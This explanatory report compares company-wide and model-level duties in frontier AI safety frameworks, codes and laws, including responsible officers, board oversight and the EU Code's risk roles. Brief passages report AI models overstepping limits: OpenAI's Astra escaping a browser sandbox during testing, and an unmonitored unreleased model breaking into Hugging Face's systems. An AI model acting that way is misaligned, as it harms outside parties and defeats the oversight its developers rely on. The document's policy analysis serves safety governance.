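# Company-wide duties in frontier AI safety frameworks and codes of practice, and how far laws copied them

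## Safety frameworks, and how a duty on the company differs from a duty on a model

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a developer of the most capable AI models publishes how it assesses and manages severe risks from them, such as helping people make biological weapons or carry out large-scale attacks on computer systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them.

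Safety frameworks contain duties tied to particular models and duties on the company as a whole. People usually describe only the first kind, which require a company to test each model and add a safeguard if it turns out to be dangerous. The second kind include keeping a responsible officer in post and protecting employees who report a breach. A company releasing its tenth model has to test that model, but it does not have to appoint another officer.

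### The if-then rule

Under the rule about models, the developer sets capability thresholds, which are dangerous capabilities it names in advance, and states which safeguard it will have in place if a model reaches each one. It then tests its models against the thresholds during development.

One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, concerns AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. For models that pass this threshold, Anthropic commits to maintaining AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, controls on which users may bypass the classifiers, rewards for outsiders who find ways around them, and security measures. Anthropic still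 listed this version, 3.4, as current on 2 December 2026.

The version 2 series of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set a stricter written rule. A model that passed a threshold required the ASL-3 safeguards, and if Anthropic could not implement them immediately, it had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. Anthropic had also committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Williams and Freund report that version 3.0 dropped the pause commitment in February 2026 and turned several of the more demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. They add that an escape clause had always made the old commitments conditional.

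OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which dates from December 2023, has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release.

OpenAI first had to act on the Critical level in August 2026, after concluding that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a forthcoming model (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). One way for a model to reach that level in cybersecurity is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, reported that OpenAI had decided the model did cross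 the threshold. In one assessment, Astra had broken out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox and run commands on the machine underneath. OpenAI itself judged both that Astra had crossed the threshold and, in the same announcement, that its new safeguards were sufficient for release.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, follows the same pattern, with thresholds that the company calls Critical Capability Levels.

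Public authorities have produced three texts that draw on these frameworks. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), published on 10 July 2025, describes how companies can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act for models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, places similar duties on large developers. A company can keep its legal documents separate from its voluntary framework, as Anthropic does for statutory requirements that go beyond its policy.

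### Trigger and substance

Each duty in these documents has a trigger and a substance. The trigger is the fact that makes the duty apply, such as the computing power a developer used to train a model, a capability the model has shown, or the company's revenue. The substance is what the company has to do. A company performs a model-level duty separately for each of its models, and an entity-level, or company-wide, duty once, however many models it has. The trigger does not determine whether a duty is model-level or entity-level, as the following four clauses show.

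| Clause | Trigger | Substance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: published analysis of one model's risks | The company publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public | Once for each such model |
| Anthropic: post of Responsible Scaling Officer | None beyond the policy itself | Once for the company |
| The Code: allocation of responsibility for systemic risk | The company has a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Once for the company |
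| Anthropic: ASL-3 security standard | A model passes a capability threshold | Once, across the company's networks, devices and staff |

The clearest example of a duty on the company is Anthropic's commitment to keep one designated member of staff responsible for implementing its policy. The commitment would apply even in a year when Anthropic released no models. Much of this officer's work concerns individual models, since it includes approving decisions to develop or deploy them, but the company has one officer for all of them.

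The security standard is in practice a duty on the company, though it is easy to mistake for a rule about a model because a model's capability triggers it. In the plans that Anthropic published in October 2024, and described as non-binding, every employee's computer would run only approved software, the company would buy those computers directly from vetted manufacturers, and specialists would sweep the premises for surveillance devices. A company cannot do this for one model and leave out the rest, so most of the work is already done when a second model crosses the same threshold. The Code's clause works the same way. One qualifying model brings the company under it, and the company then has to define who manages systemic risk at each level of the organisation.

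Even the model-level clause in the table is not strictly tied to single models. Anthropic notes that a developer might cover a broad category of models with one analysis, so a new release would not need its own. As a company groups more models together, a per-model duty becomes more like a company-wide one.

In a fourth combination, a fact about the company triggers a duty that recurs with each model. Under SB 53, for example, only developers above a revenue threshold have to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model.

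### The case for regulating companies

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued that legislators should base both the trigger and the substance of a law on the company. They wanted the law to apply to developers because of facts about the developer, and its requirements to address the developer's activities as a whole. They left open how strict the requirements should be, in part because they thought they might disagree with each other about it. Dean W. Ball was a policy researcher who joined the White House science office before the paper came out, and Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale.

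They mainly criticize the use of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a trigger. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models above 10^26 operations. No research had found that models above that threshold were especially likely to be dangerous. The bill's supporters meant the threshold as a rough proxy for the next generation of models after GPT-4.

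The proxy started to fail almost at once. In the same month, OpenAI released o1, whose gains came much more from reinforcement learning and from reasoning before it answered than from a bigger training run. A small version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Other leading developers soon adopted the method. The number of operations used to train a model doesn't account for the capability it gains from more time to think when it is used.

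Counting the operations is also difficult. Developers train models on text that other models have generated, and someone has to decide whether to count the compute used to generate it, as well as the work lost when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier checkpoint. A model that kept learning after release would have no obvious end to its training. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a legislator could settle each of these issues. But they worry that, because several answers are defensible, two states with the same threshold on paper could disagree about whether it covers a given model, and developers would pick the counting method that keeps them under the threshold.

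Toner and Fist, who summarised expert workshops on frontier regulation in 2023, had already raised the last point. They compared it to the American rule requiring banks to report transactions above $10,000, which led people to split large payments into smaller ones. They were otherwise less critical of compute, which they called relatively straightforward to define, measure and verify. That was fair when nearly all the compute went into one initial training run. By mid-2025, according to industry estimates that Ball and Ramakrishnan cite, later stages of training took 10 to 20 percent of the total, and many observers expected the share to grow.

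A fixed compute threshold also becomes too broad over time. Once training at that scale is routine, the threshold covers companies well behind the frontier, and a small regulator has to divide its attention among all of them. The regulator could keep raising the threshold, but a higher one would be no better as a measure of risk.

The companies' own if-then rules are triggered by dangerous capabilities themselves rather than by a proxy. Ball and Ramakrishnan think they are a poor basis for deciding whom a statute covers, because experts still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, and because these properties may emerge partway through training, when they are hardest to detect. Worse, a developer that comes under the law only once it finds a dangerous capability has a reason not to look for one.

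There is some evidence for this last worry. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave a similar reason for rewriting its policy in 2026, saying that it had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold because doing so would bring very costly safeguards or even a pause. The Astra case is evidence against it, since OpenAI announced its finding within a day and accepted weeks of delay. But OpenAI was following a voluntary framework, under which it judged for itself when the safeguards were good enough. A company might be slower to report a finding that brought in a regulator.

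The argument most relevant to company-wide duties is that some risks are not properties of models. For example, a foreign state could steal a powerful algorithmic secret that a developer had guarded badly, then use it to build its own models. Testing the developer's models would not have revealed the problem, and adding safeguards to them would not have fixed it.

A year after the paper, OpenAI provided a real example when one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of the model's hacking ability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI explained that it had concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards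 it was using on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. The company's decision about where to switch on its protections therefore mattered as well as the model's capability, and an evaluation of the model alone would not have shown that. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to "evolve" its framework, which the press called "rewriting", to take better account of the environments in which its models operate.

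Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier AI with banks and drugs. American law regulates many financial firms as firms, because a failure in a bank's internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight. It regulates medicines one product at a time, since a manufacturer's later actions do not usually make a pill that has left the factory more dangerous. They place frontier AI with the banks, because the developer keeps running and changing the service and attackers keep probing it.

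### A $1 billion trigger, and a hybrid

One illustrative definition of a "covered frontier developer" is anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The $1 billion figure is a placeholder, and a legislator could instead count only spending on compute or combine several measures. A spending threshold is attractive because companies' budgets change more slowly than their models, and a generalist legislator can understand budgets. A high enough threshold also excludes start-ups.

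With a company trigger, lawmakers also don't have to define a "new" model. A law that requires a report for every new model needs that definition, which is hard to write because developers constantly fine-tune, combine and extend the models they already have. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the developer report at regular intervals on all its models and systems, and also whenever it makes a major decision likely to raise capability or risk substantially, whatever it calls that decision. Anthropic has since voluntarily adopted something close to this. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with separate analyses in between for models that go significantly beyond those already covered.

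Ball and Ramakrishnan also allow for a hybrid, which they call a sensible intermediate step. A statute would apply to any developer that has trained at least one model above 10^26 operations, or at a compute cost of at least $100 million, and would impose duties on the company's whole conduct, including its governance and its defences against malicious insiders. This has the same form as the Code's clause in the table above. A badly set compute threshold can still leave out a company that should be covered, but the weaknesses of a compute trigger matter less than they would in a fully model-based law, because a covered company's duties are not limited to the models that exceed the threshold.

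One objection to their preferred design is that a developer might evade the spending trigger by dividing its research budget among several legal entities, each below $1 billion. They reply that courts can already disregard the separation between a company and its owners, and that banking regulators treat firms under common control as one. They add that an attempt would be conspicuous with so few companies at the frontier. This seems right about subsidiaries, and SB 53 similarly counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates. The reply is less convincing about which spending counts towards the budget. The draft definition covers work with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing broadly capable models, and a large technology company with many research programmes could dispute which of them have that aim.

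The other objection is that a spending trigger leaves too much out. If dangerous capabilities become cheap, a company spending far less than $1 billion could release a model that helps people make biological weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that regulating the largest developers would still be necessary, because the most advanced systems would carry risks of their own, but they concede that it might not be adequate. They admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. A second company-based regime might work if it had to cover only a few developers. Restrictions on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international coordination. They are more confident about heavy investment to make critical infrastructure harder to attack.

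This is a drawback of their proposal, and the one point on which a model trigger is clearly better. A low compute threshold that covers too many companies today might later catch a small company that should be covered. But it would miss a dangerous model that took little compute to train, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's account of o1-mini suggests such models are a serious possibility.

They sketch a range of regulation, from disclosure at the light end to something like the constant inspection of nuclear plants. In between, they mention a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board. This idea would not have been new to some developers. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic had promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer in the first version of its policy, almost two years earlier.

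## What the first frameworks asked of the company, 2023 and 2024

Five texts set the pattern for safety frameworks in 2023 and 2024. Four of them placed duties on the company as a whole, and only Google DeepMind's was almost entirely about models. Anthropic's policy, for example, included a Responsible Scaling Officer from the start alongside its rules about models, and other early texts also combined company-wide duties with rules about models. The oldest text, a list of promises that companies made to the White House, had company-wide duties but no capability thresholds.

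### The White House commitments, July 2023

The Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments in July 2023. The seven signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the privacy group EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023).

Several commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) concern individual models. The companies promised to red-team every major new model they released to the public, which means having testers attack it to find dangerous behaviour. They also promised to publish a report on each significant release, covering its safety tests and the limitations they found, and to reward outsiders who discovered weaknesses.

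The third commitment is about the company, which must protect the weights of its unreleased models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training and all a thief would need to run a copy. Each company would give access only to people whose jobs required it, store the weights in a secure environment, and establish "a robust insider threat detection program" to the standard it already used for its most valuable trade secrets. Such a programme monitors employees, and a company has one workforce however many models it trains. The signatories also agreed to set up or join a forum for sharing safety information with governments and competitors. They committed to "empowering trust and safety teams" as well, but the phrase is so vague that it is hard to see how a company could breach it.

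Under a note on scope, commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any on the market at the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The security pledge referred to the weights of "models in scope", so, read strictly, it did not require an insider-threat programme from a signatory whose best model was no more powerful than GPT-4. A model therefore triggered the duty by being more powerful than competitors' products, whether or not the company had found a dangerous capability in it.

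These promises took effect immediately. None of the eight commitments required a responsible officer, a role for the board, or a way for staff to report breaches.

### Anthropic's safety levels, and eight commitments beside them

Two months later, Anthropic (2023) introduced its policy as a series of "technical and organizational protocols", and version 1.0 has a technical part and an organizational part.

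The technical part sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic adapted from the biosafety levels American laboratories use for handling dangerous pathogens. A chess program was ASL-1 and needed no safeguards. Claude 2 was ASL-2, and Anthropic believed the other frontier models of the day were too. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. For each level, Anthropic had to have containment measures ready before it trained or stored a model, and deployment measures ready before anyone used it.

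Anthropic would test for the next level every three months and whenever a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted upwards for better training methods. The tests were meant to give a warning while the model would still need six times its effective compute to reach the real danger point, so that fourfold growth between tests could not take it past that point. If a model failed a test and the next level's containment measures weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training.

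After these rules came eight procedural commitments, which Anthropic said "apply at all ASLs". One was a model-level duty, to publish evaluation results after a release where possible. The others mostly bound the company:

- The board had to approve any change to the policy, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of Anthropic's governing bodies.
- The board and the Trust would promptly receive the results of safety-level evaluations.
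- Contracts with distribution partners had to bind them to the same or similar safety measures.
- Anthropic would write down and test its internal safety procedures, such as pausing a training run.
- It would manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause.
- A designated member of staff would make sure that the company carried out its commitments, and would report to the board and the Trust every quarter, "explicitly noting any deficiencies".
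- The company would adopt a policy for reporting noncompliance, with room for anonymous reports.

All of these were firm except the last, the staff's reporting channel, which Anthropic promised only "as part of reaching ASL-3". It is strange that staff had to wait for the channel when the officer started work immediately, since an employee could already have seen the company break an ASL-2 commitment. Anthropic may have reasoned that the temptation to break commitments would begin at ASL-3, where it expected the requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints". By version 2.2, in May 2025, Anthropic had committed to an anonymous reporting process while all its models were still at ASL-2.

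Anthropic carried over much of its policy from the White House text, as the security rules for ASL-2 show. It repeated the pledge on weights almost word for word, including the insider-threat programme, and added training for every employee, visitor logs and regular reviews of suppliers. It also applied the pledge to its existing models, whereas the White House text covered only models beyond the frontier. Anthropic wrote in the same passage that it did not believe merely possessing those models posed a significant risk of catastrophe, so its danger thresholds alone would not explain these rules.

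### Safety levels become sets of safeguards

Anthropic used "ASL" in three ways in version 1.0. It introduced the levels as capability thresholds, then applied the term to models ("an ASL-3 model"), and then explained in a footnote that the label referred primarily to "a specific set of safety measures". The footnote's definition is closest to the biosafety levels on which ASLs were modelled, which are specifications for laboratories.

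Version 2.0, which took effect on 15 October 2024, made the footnote's meaning official. It defined an ASL Standard as "a set of technical and operational measures" for training and deploying models safely. A separate Capability Threshold determined when Anthropic had to move up to a higher standard. In the main text, this moved the safety levels from models to safeguards, though Anthropic had intended something like this from the beginning.

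In version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy, an ASL-3 model needed both the ASL-3 containment and deployment measures. After the separation, a threshold could require one set without the other. In version 2.2, a model that passed the threshold for helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction required both the ASL-3 deployment and security standards. A model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic required only the security standard and a written argument that the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own.

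In version 2.0, a model's capabilities still determined when a higher standard applied, so the update changed the description of the safeguards more than it changed who had which duties.

### OpenAI's team, advisory group and board

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, the company would score each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, both with and without safeguards, in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and the model's ability to act autonomously. It could deploy only models that scored medium or below with safeguards, and could keep developing only those that scored high or below. If a model was heading for a high score without safeguards, OpenAI also had to tighten security against theft.

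All of that is model-level, but the framework needed people to apply it, and OpenAI described them in more detail than Anthropic had. One of its worked examples concerns a newly trained model that scores high on persuasion:

1. The Preparedness team, a permanent group that runs the tests, puts the score and its evidence in a monthly report.
2. The chair of the Safety Advisory Group, a panel drawn from across the company, accepts the evidence. This rules out release without safeguards, and the group agrees a plan for them.
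3. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive has designated, makes the decision.
4. The board receives all the documents and can overrule it.
5. An outside auditor confirms the improved score before release, "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found".

The power in this arrangement lies with OpenAI's leadership, at the third step. Leadership appointed the advisory group, in consultation with the board, and could decide without it. OpenAI specified that the group could not "filibuster". OpenAI also said the board "may reverse a decision", but it described the board as its ultimate governing body, which could presumably overrule a chief executive anyway. The promise that directors would receive the documents without having to ask for them was probably more useful, because a board can't reverse a decision it doesn't know about.

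In clauses that had less to do with scoring, OpenAI committed to keep searching for "unknown unknowns", meaning catastrophic risks outside its four areas. The advisory group would call safety drills, with a recommended minimum of one a year, partly to test how well the organisation's responses withstood "the pressures of our business or our culture". Independent auditors would check the evaluations, although the advisory group, the leadership or the board would decide how often.

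OpenAI made no provision for employees who thought the company was breaking its framework, though any team could propose changes to the text. Unlike Anthropic, it did not make one person responsible for carrying out the whole policy.

In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said that the advisory group was in place and that the board had formed a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with oversight of major model releases.

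### Google DeepMind and the Seoul summit, May 2024

The usual description of safety frameworks fits Google DeepMind's best. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which Google DeepMind (2024) announced on 17 May 2024, addressed severe risks "at the model level". Google would test its models each time their effective compute grew sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. When a model reached the early-warning threshold for a dangerous capability, the company would write a response plan, choosing from five levels of security and four levels of deployment safeguards. Some of the higher security levels would have changed working conditions for many staff, such as by confining work on raw models to tamper-resistant workstations. But Google presented them as options for particular capabilities and did not commit to adopting them across the company.

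Google's framework included no responsible officer, no role for the board and no channel for staff. Under future work, Google wrote that it was exploring whether to alert "relevant stakeholder bodies" when a model reached a threshold, and how to involve independent third parties. The model-level part was also still a plan, which Google aimed to implement by early 2025.

Google intended the document to complement its existing safety practices, so the missing clauses don't prove that nobody at Google was in charge. They do show what Google thought belonged in such a document. Google described the general approach behind the frameworks as "responsible capability scaling" and listed its core components as identifying dangerous capability levels, detecting them, planning safeguards in advance and, where appropriate, involving outsiders. It cited Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents to support this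 list but left out their provisions on officers, reports and boards.

Four days later Google signed a text that did include commitments on internal governance. The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Sixteen organisations had agreed to them, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in an archive of AI policy documents. The signatories included Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai.

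Five of the eight numbered paragraphs follow the if-then pattern. They commit a signatory to assess its models, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explain how it will stay below them, and in the extreme not develop or deploy a model at all. They also commit it to keep investing in its ability to do these things. The sixth paragraph concerns the company itself, which must develop and continuously review "internal accountability and governance frameworks" and assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources". The last two cover transparency to the public and governments, and outsiders' role in checking that the company follows its framework.

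The sixth paragraph was the first of these clauses to mention resources in general terms, and it committed far more companies than had published a framework. But it required little. It set no minimum and named no officer or board, so a signatory could give the job to one junior employee and declare the resources sufficient. Each signatory also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France.

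The UK government said that the Seoul commitments built on the American ones. Their opening text closely repeats the White House list, including the pledge to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards". It lists this investment as current best practice, outside the numbered paragraphs about thresholds.

### The five texts compared

| Text | Main model-level clauses | Company-wide clauses already firm | Promised for later | Absent |
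|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Red-team and report on major releases | Insider-threat programme; information-sharing forum | None | Officer; board role; staff reporting channel |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Test for the next safety level; pause if safeguards are not ready | Officer; quarterly report to the board; board approval of changes; planning for a pause; insider-threat programme | Staff reporting channel, at ASL-3 | Protection from retaliation, in the procedural commitments |
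| OpenAI, December 2023 | Score each model; restrict deployment and development by score | Preparedness team; advisory group; monthly reports; board power of reversal; search for unknown risks | None | Officer for the whole policy; staff reporting channel |
| Google, May 2024 | Early-warning tests; response plan for each model that passes them | None | Alerts to "stakeholder bodies"; outside involvement | Officer; board role; staff reporting channel |
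| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Assess risks, set thresholds and stay below them | Internal governance, roles and resources; insider-threat safeguards | Publication of the framework itself | Officer; board role; staff reporting channel |

Two of the three frameworks that companies wrote for themselves gave the board a role, and one of the three made a single person responsible for the policy. None had a working channel for staff to report a breach.

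This record is stronger than the best-known early comparison suggests. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) covered the same three frameworks in August 2024. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that they included "intentions to explore accountability mechanisms", such as oversight by boards or third parties. This fairly describes Google's framework, but Anthropic had already committed to quarterly reports to its board, and OpenAI's monthly reports and board review also went beyond an intention to explore. METR probably described the frameworks this way because it was looking for what they had in common, and on governance they shared only what Google's contained.

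METR knew these documents well. Under its earlier name, ARC Evals, it was developing the idea of a responsible scaling policy before Anthropic adopted one, and both Anthropic and Google thanked it for its help.

### Whether the company's duties depended on the thresholds

Frameworks are usually described as rules about models. A framework with company-wide clauses can still fit that description, because those clauses might have been included only to make the rules about models work. One way to check is to imagine removing every capability threshold from the text and see what each clause would still require.

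Without thresholds or safety levels, some clauses would require nothing. Anthropic's promise to keep its finances ready for a pause made sense only because a model might reach a threshold and force one. Its procedure for a model that overshot a safety level during training would never apply. Under that procedure, staff would immediately lock down the weights and convene the chief executive and the head of information security to consider deleting them. Most of OpenAI's process for getting from a test score to board review would also require nothing, as would much of the sixth paragraph of the Seoul commitments, which treats governance as a means of keeping the first five.

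The companies' own explanations also suggest that governance commitments were a means of carrying out the rest of each framework. Anthropic wrote that its procedural commitments were there "to ensure verifiable compliance" with the rest of its policy.

The insider-threat programme, by contrast, is the clearest example of a duty independent of thresholds. Seven companies promised it in a text without thresholds, and Anthropic then applied it to models whose possession it did not consider a significant catastrophic risk. In Seoul, sixteen organisations endorsed the same kind of safeguard separately from their thresholds. It was also an easy promise to make, since a company with valuable trade secrets would want to catch staff who steal them whether or not it worried about catastrophe.

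OpenAI's search for unknown risks also passes the test, and for a better reason. A company can write thresholds only for dangers that someone has already thought of, and OpenAI set up the search to find the others. Its safety drills would also still serve most of their purpose, because a company can face an emergency that no test predicted.

The officer and the board reports are harder to classify. Anthropic's officer had to ensure that the company kept its commitments, the most important of which involved thresholds. But even without the thresholds, the company would still have had to publish a description of each significant new model, enforce an acceptable use policy, train its staff in security and control access to the weights. Those duties would have given the officer enough to report each quarter. The noncompliance policy could have covered them too, though Anthropic's decision to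 delay it until ASL-3 suggests that the company was thinking mainly of the thresholds.

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing why a duty exists with when it applies. People who call the frameworks model-level are mostly right about why the companies wrote these clauses, but wrong about when the clauses applied. Anthropic, for example, created its officer largely to apply the safety levels, but the officer had to be in post before any model reached a dangerous level.

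When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it stopped building its recommendations around safety levels but kept governance commitments that it described as similar to the earlier ones. This suggests that Anthropic saw a use for the officer beyond the scheme of levels that the post was created to serve, though the evidence is only partial because the rewritten policy still has capability thresholds.

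## Responsible officers, boards and who approves a decision

Anthropic created its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) in 2023 to make sure the company kept its safety commitments. The officer now also approves decisions to develop and deploy models, and shares the most important of these decisions with the chief executive. At OpenAI, the chief executive makes decisions on the advice of an internal group. At both companies, the board usually learns of a decision or can reverse it, but seldom has to approve it first. The EU's Code of Practice instead starts from the idea that the executive who monitors risk should not also run research or product development.

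### Anthropic's officer and chief executive

Version 3.4 of the policy contains a list of six duties for the RSO, which Anthropic describes as incomplete. The officer:

- proposes changes to the policy when it needs them
- approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments
- reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy
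- oversees how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work has enough resources
- receives and deals with reports that the company may have broken the policy
- makes judgement calls about what the policy means and how it applies.

This post gives one person a lot of power, because they help write the rules, interpret them, make decisions under them and hear complaints that someone has broken them.

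The largest decisions go through Anthropic's periodic Risk Report, in four steps:

1. The company's own experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff criticise the draft, looking for weak methods and missing evidence. Trusted outsiders usually comment too.
3. The chief executive and the RSO review the report and the comments. They make "the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate, and about any development or deployment plans that depend on it.
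4. After approving the report, they promptly send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, together with their decisions and the staff's comments.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the trust has five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company and choose a majority of its directors.

Directors and trustees therefore hear about an ordinary decision after the two executives have made it. They have no vote on it, and the company can act without waiting for their reaction. They do receive the critical comments as well as the finished report, which helps because executives summarising a dispute might play down the side that lost.

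The board and the trust do each have to approve the Risk Report explicitly if "marginal risk analysis" plays "a major role" in Anthropic's decision to go ahead. Anthropic uses this term for the argument that its systems add relatively little danger, given the risks that other companies' systems pose anyway. The extra check makes sense because a company under commercial pressure can nearly always find a rival that seems no more careful, so it could easily overuse this argument.

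When Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies even partly on a comparison with competitors, it has to include extra analysis in the report. The board and the trust have to approve the decision only if that reliance is major. Anthropic does not name anyone to decide whether it is, but interpreting the policy is the RSO's job. The RSO is also one of the two executives who would have to submit the decision to the board, and so can probably rule on whether they have to.

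Many releases will fall between Risk Reports. The RSO still has to approve the relevant decisions, but the separate analyses that Anthropic publishes in between have no equivalent of the Risk Reports' procedure for notifying the board and the trust. However, in version 3.2 (April 2026), Anthropic promised the trustees regular briefings, let them request an outside review of a Risk Report, and gave them approval over the choice of reviewers.

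### OpenAI's advisory group, and the other developers

The second version of OpenAI's framework, published in April 2025, keeps the basic structure of the 2023 version. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The chief executive appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can accept any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can ask for information.

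The advisory group has no veto, so its influence depends on what happens when leadership ignores it. If a chief executive releases a model against its recommendation, the committee can discover the disagreement, which is a real deterrent if the committee looks for it. The committee has been better informed since September 2024, when OpenAI said that its leaders would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee and the full board could delay a release until the company had dealt with their concerns. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that the committee could order safeguards or halt a release.

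Google DeepMind left governance almost entirely out of its first framework. The February 2025 version named three bodies that might review and approve the company's plan for a model that had reached an early-warning threshold: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. It listed these as examples, so it did not specify which of them would decide about a given model.

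Meta's framework of the same month left the decision to the company's leadership, who could approve a model, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. In August 2025 xAI, which makes the Grok models, said it intended to assign a separate "risk owner" to each major danger, such as weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. This at least gives outsiders someone to ask for, but xAI still needs someone else to check how well each owner manages the risk.

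### The Code's four responsibilities

Banks have a standard way of separating those two jobs, called the three lines of defence. The managers who take a risk, such as the heads of lending or trading, are responsible for keeping it within limits. A risk and compliance department helps set the limits and monitors whether the managers respect them. Internal auditors check the work of both groups and report to the board, so that the board does not have to rely on what management tells it.

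A lender whose bonus depends on a loan should not be the only judge of whether the loan is safe, but should keep some responsibility because the lender knows the borrower best.

Measure 8.1 of the Code, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, follows this model closely. A company that signs must define four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk, and the Code sets conditions on who should hold each one.

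| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it under the Code's conditions | Closest equivalent in a bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces risk | A committee of the board, or one or more suitable independent bodies | The board's risk committee |
| Ownership | Managing the risks, and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research, product development or other risky activities, and the managers below them | The head of lending or trading |
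| Support and monitoring | Helping with and checking on that work, including by conducting risk assessments | At least one executive who is not responsible for research, product development or similar activities | The chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Telling the board or independent body whether the whole process is adequate | Someone such as a head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate | Internal audit |

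The company has to spread these responsibilities, in whatever way suits its structure, across five levels: the board in its supervisory role (or another independent body), the senior executives, the operational teams, the internal auditors and the external auditors. Auditors are included only "if available", so the basic measure does not require a company without an internal audit department to create one.

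The conditions in the table are also optional and work as a safe harbour. If a company meets all of them, as appropriate for the risks of its models, the European Commission presumes it has fulfilled the measure. A company that meets only three can still comply, but it loses the presumption and would have to defend its own arrangement. The conditions are lighter for small and medium-sized companies. One director can take on the oversight, and the executive who monitors risk may also run research, presumably because a start-up might not have enough executives to separate the two jobs.

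Under Measure 8.2, the company's management bodies have to oversee whether the people with these responsibilities get appropriate resources. The Code lists staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power. Naming computing power separately is useful because a large budget may not give an officer access to the company's chips. Thorough testing can take a lot of computing power, and the company could use the same chips to train its next model or serve customers.

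At Anthropic, by contrast, the RSO oversees whether the policy's implementation has enough resources, while the Code gives that job to people above the officer. An officer who is short of staff and computing power can complain in either system, but under the Code someone more senior also has a duty to notice the shortage.

### A disputed release

Suppose a company has finished a new model. Most of its tests suggest that the model would give little help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. A few of the company's evaluators think the tests understated what the model can do, and one of them has just found a way around its safeguards. The chief executive has read their objections, considers the risk acceptable and wants to release the model next week.

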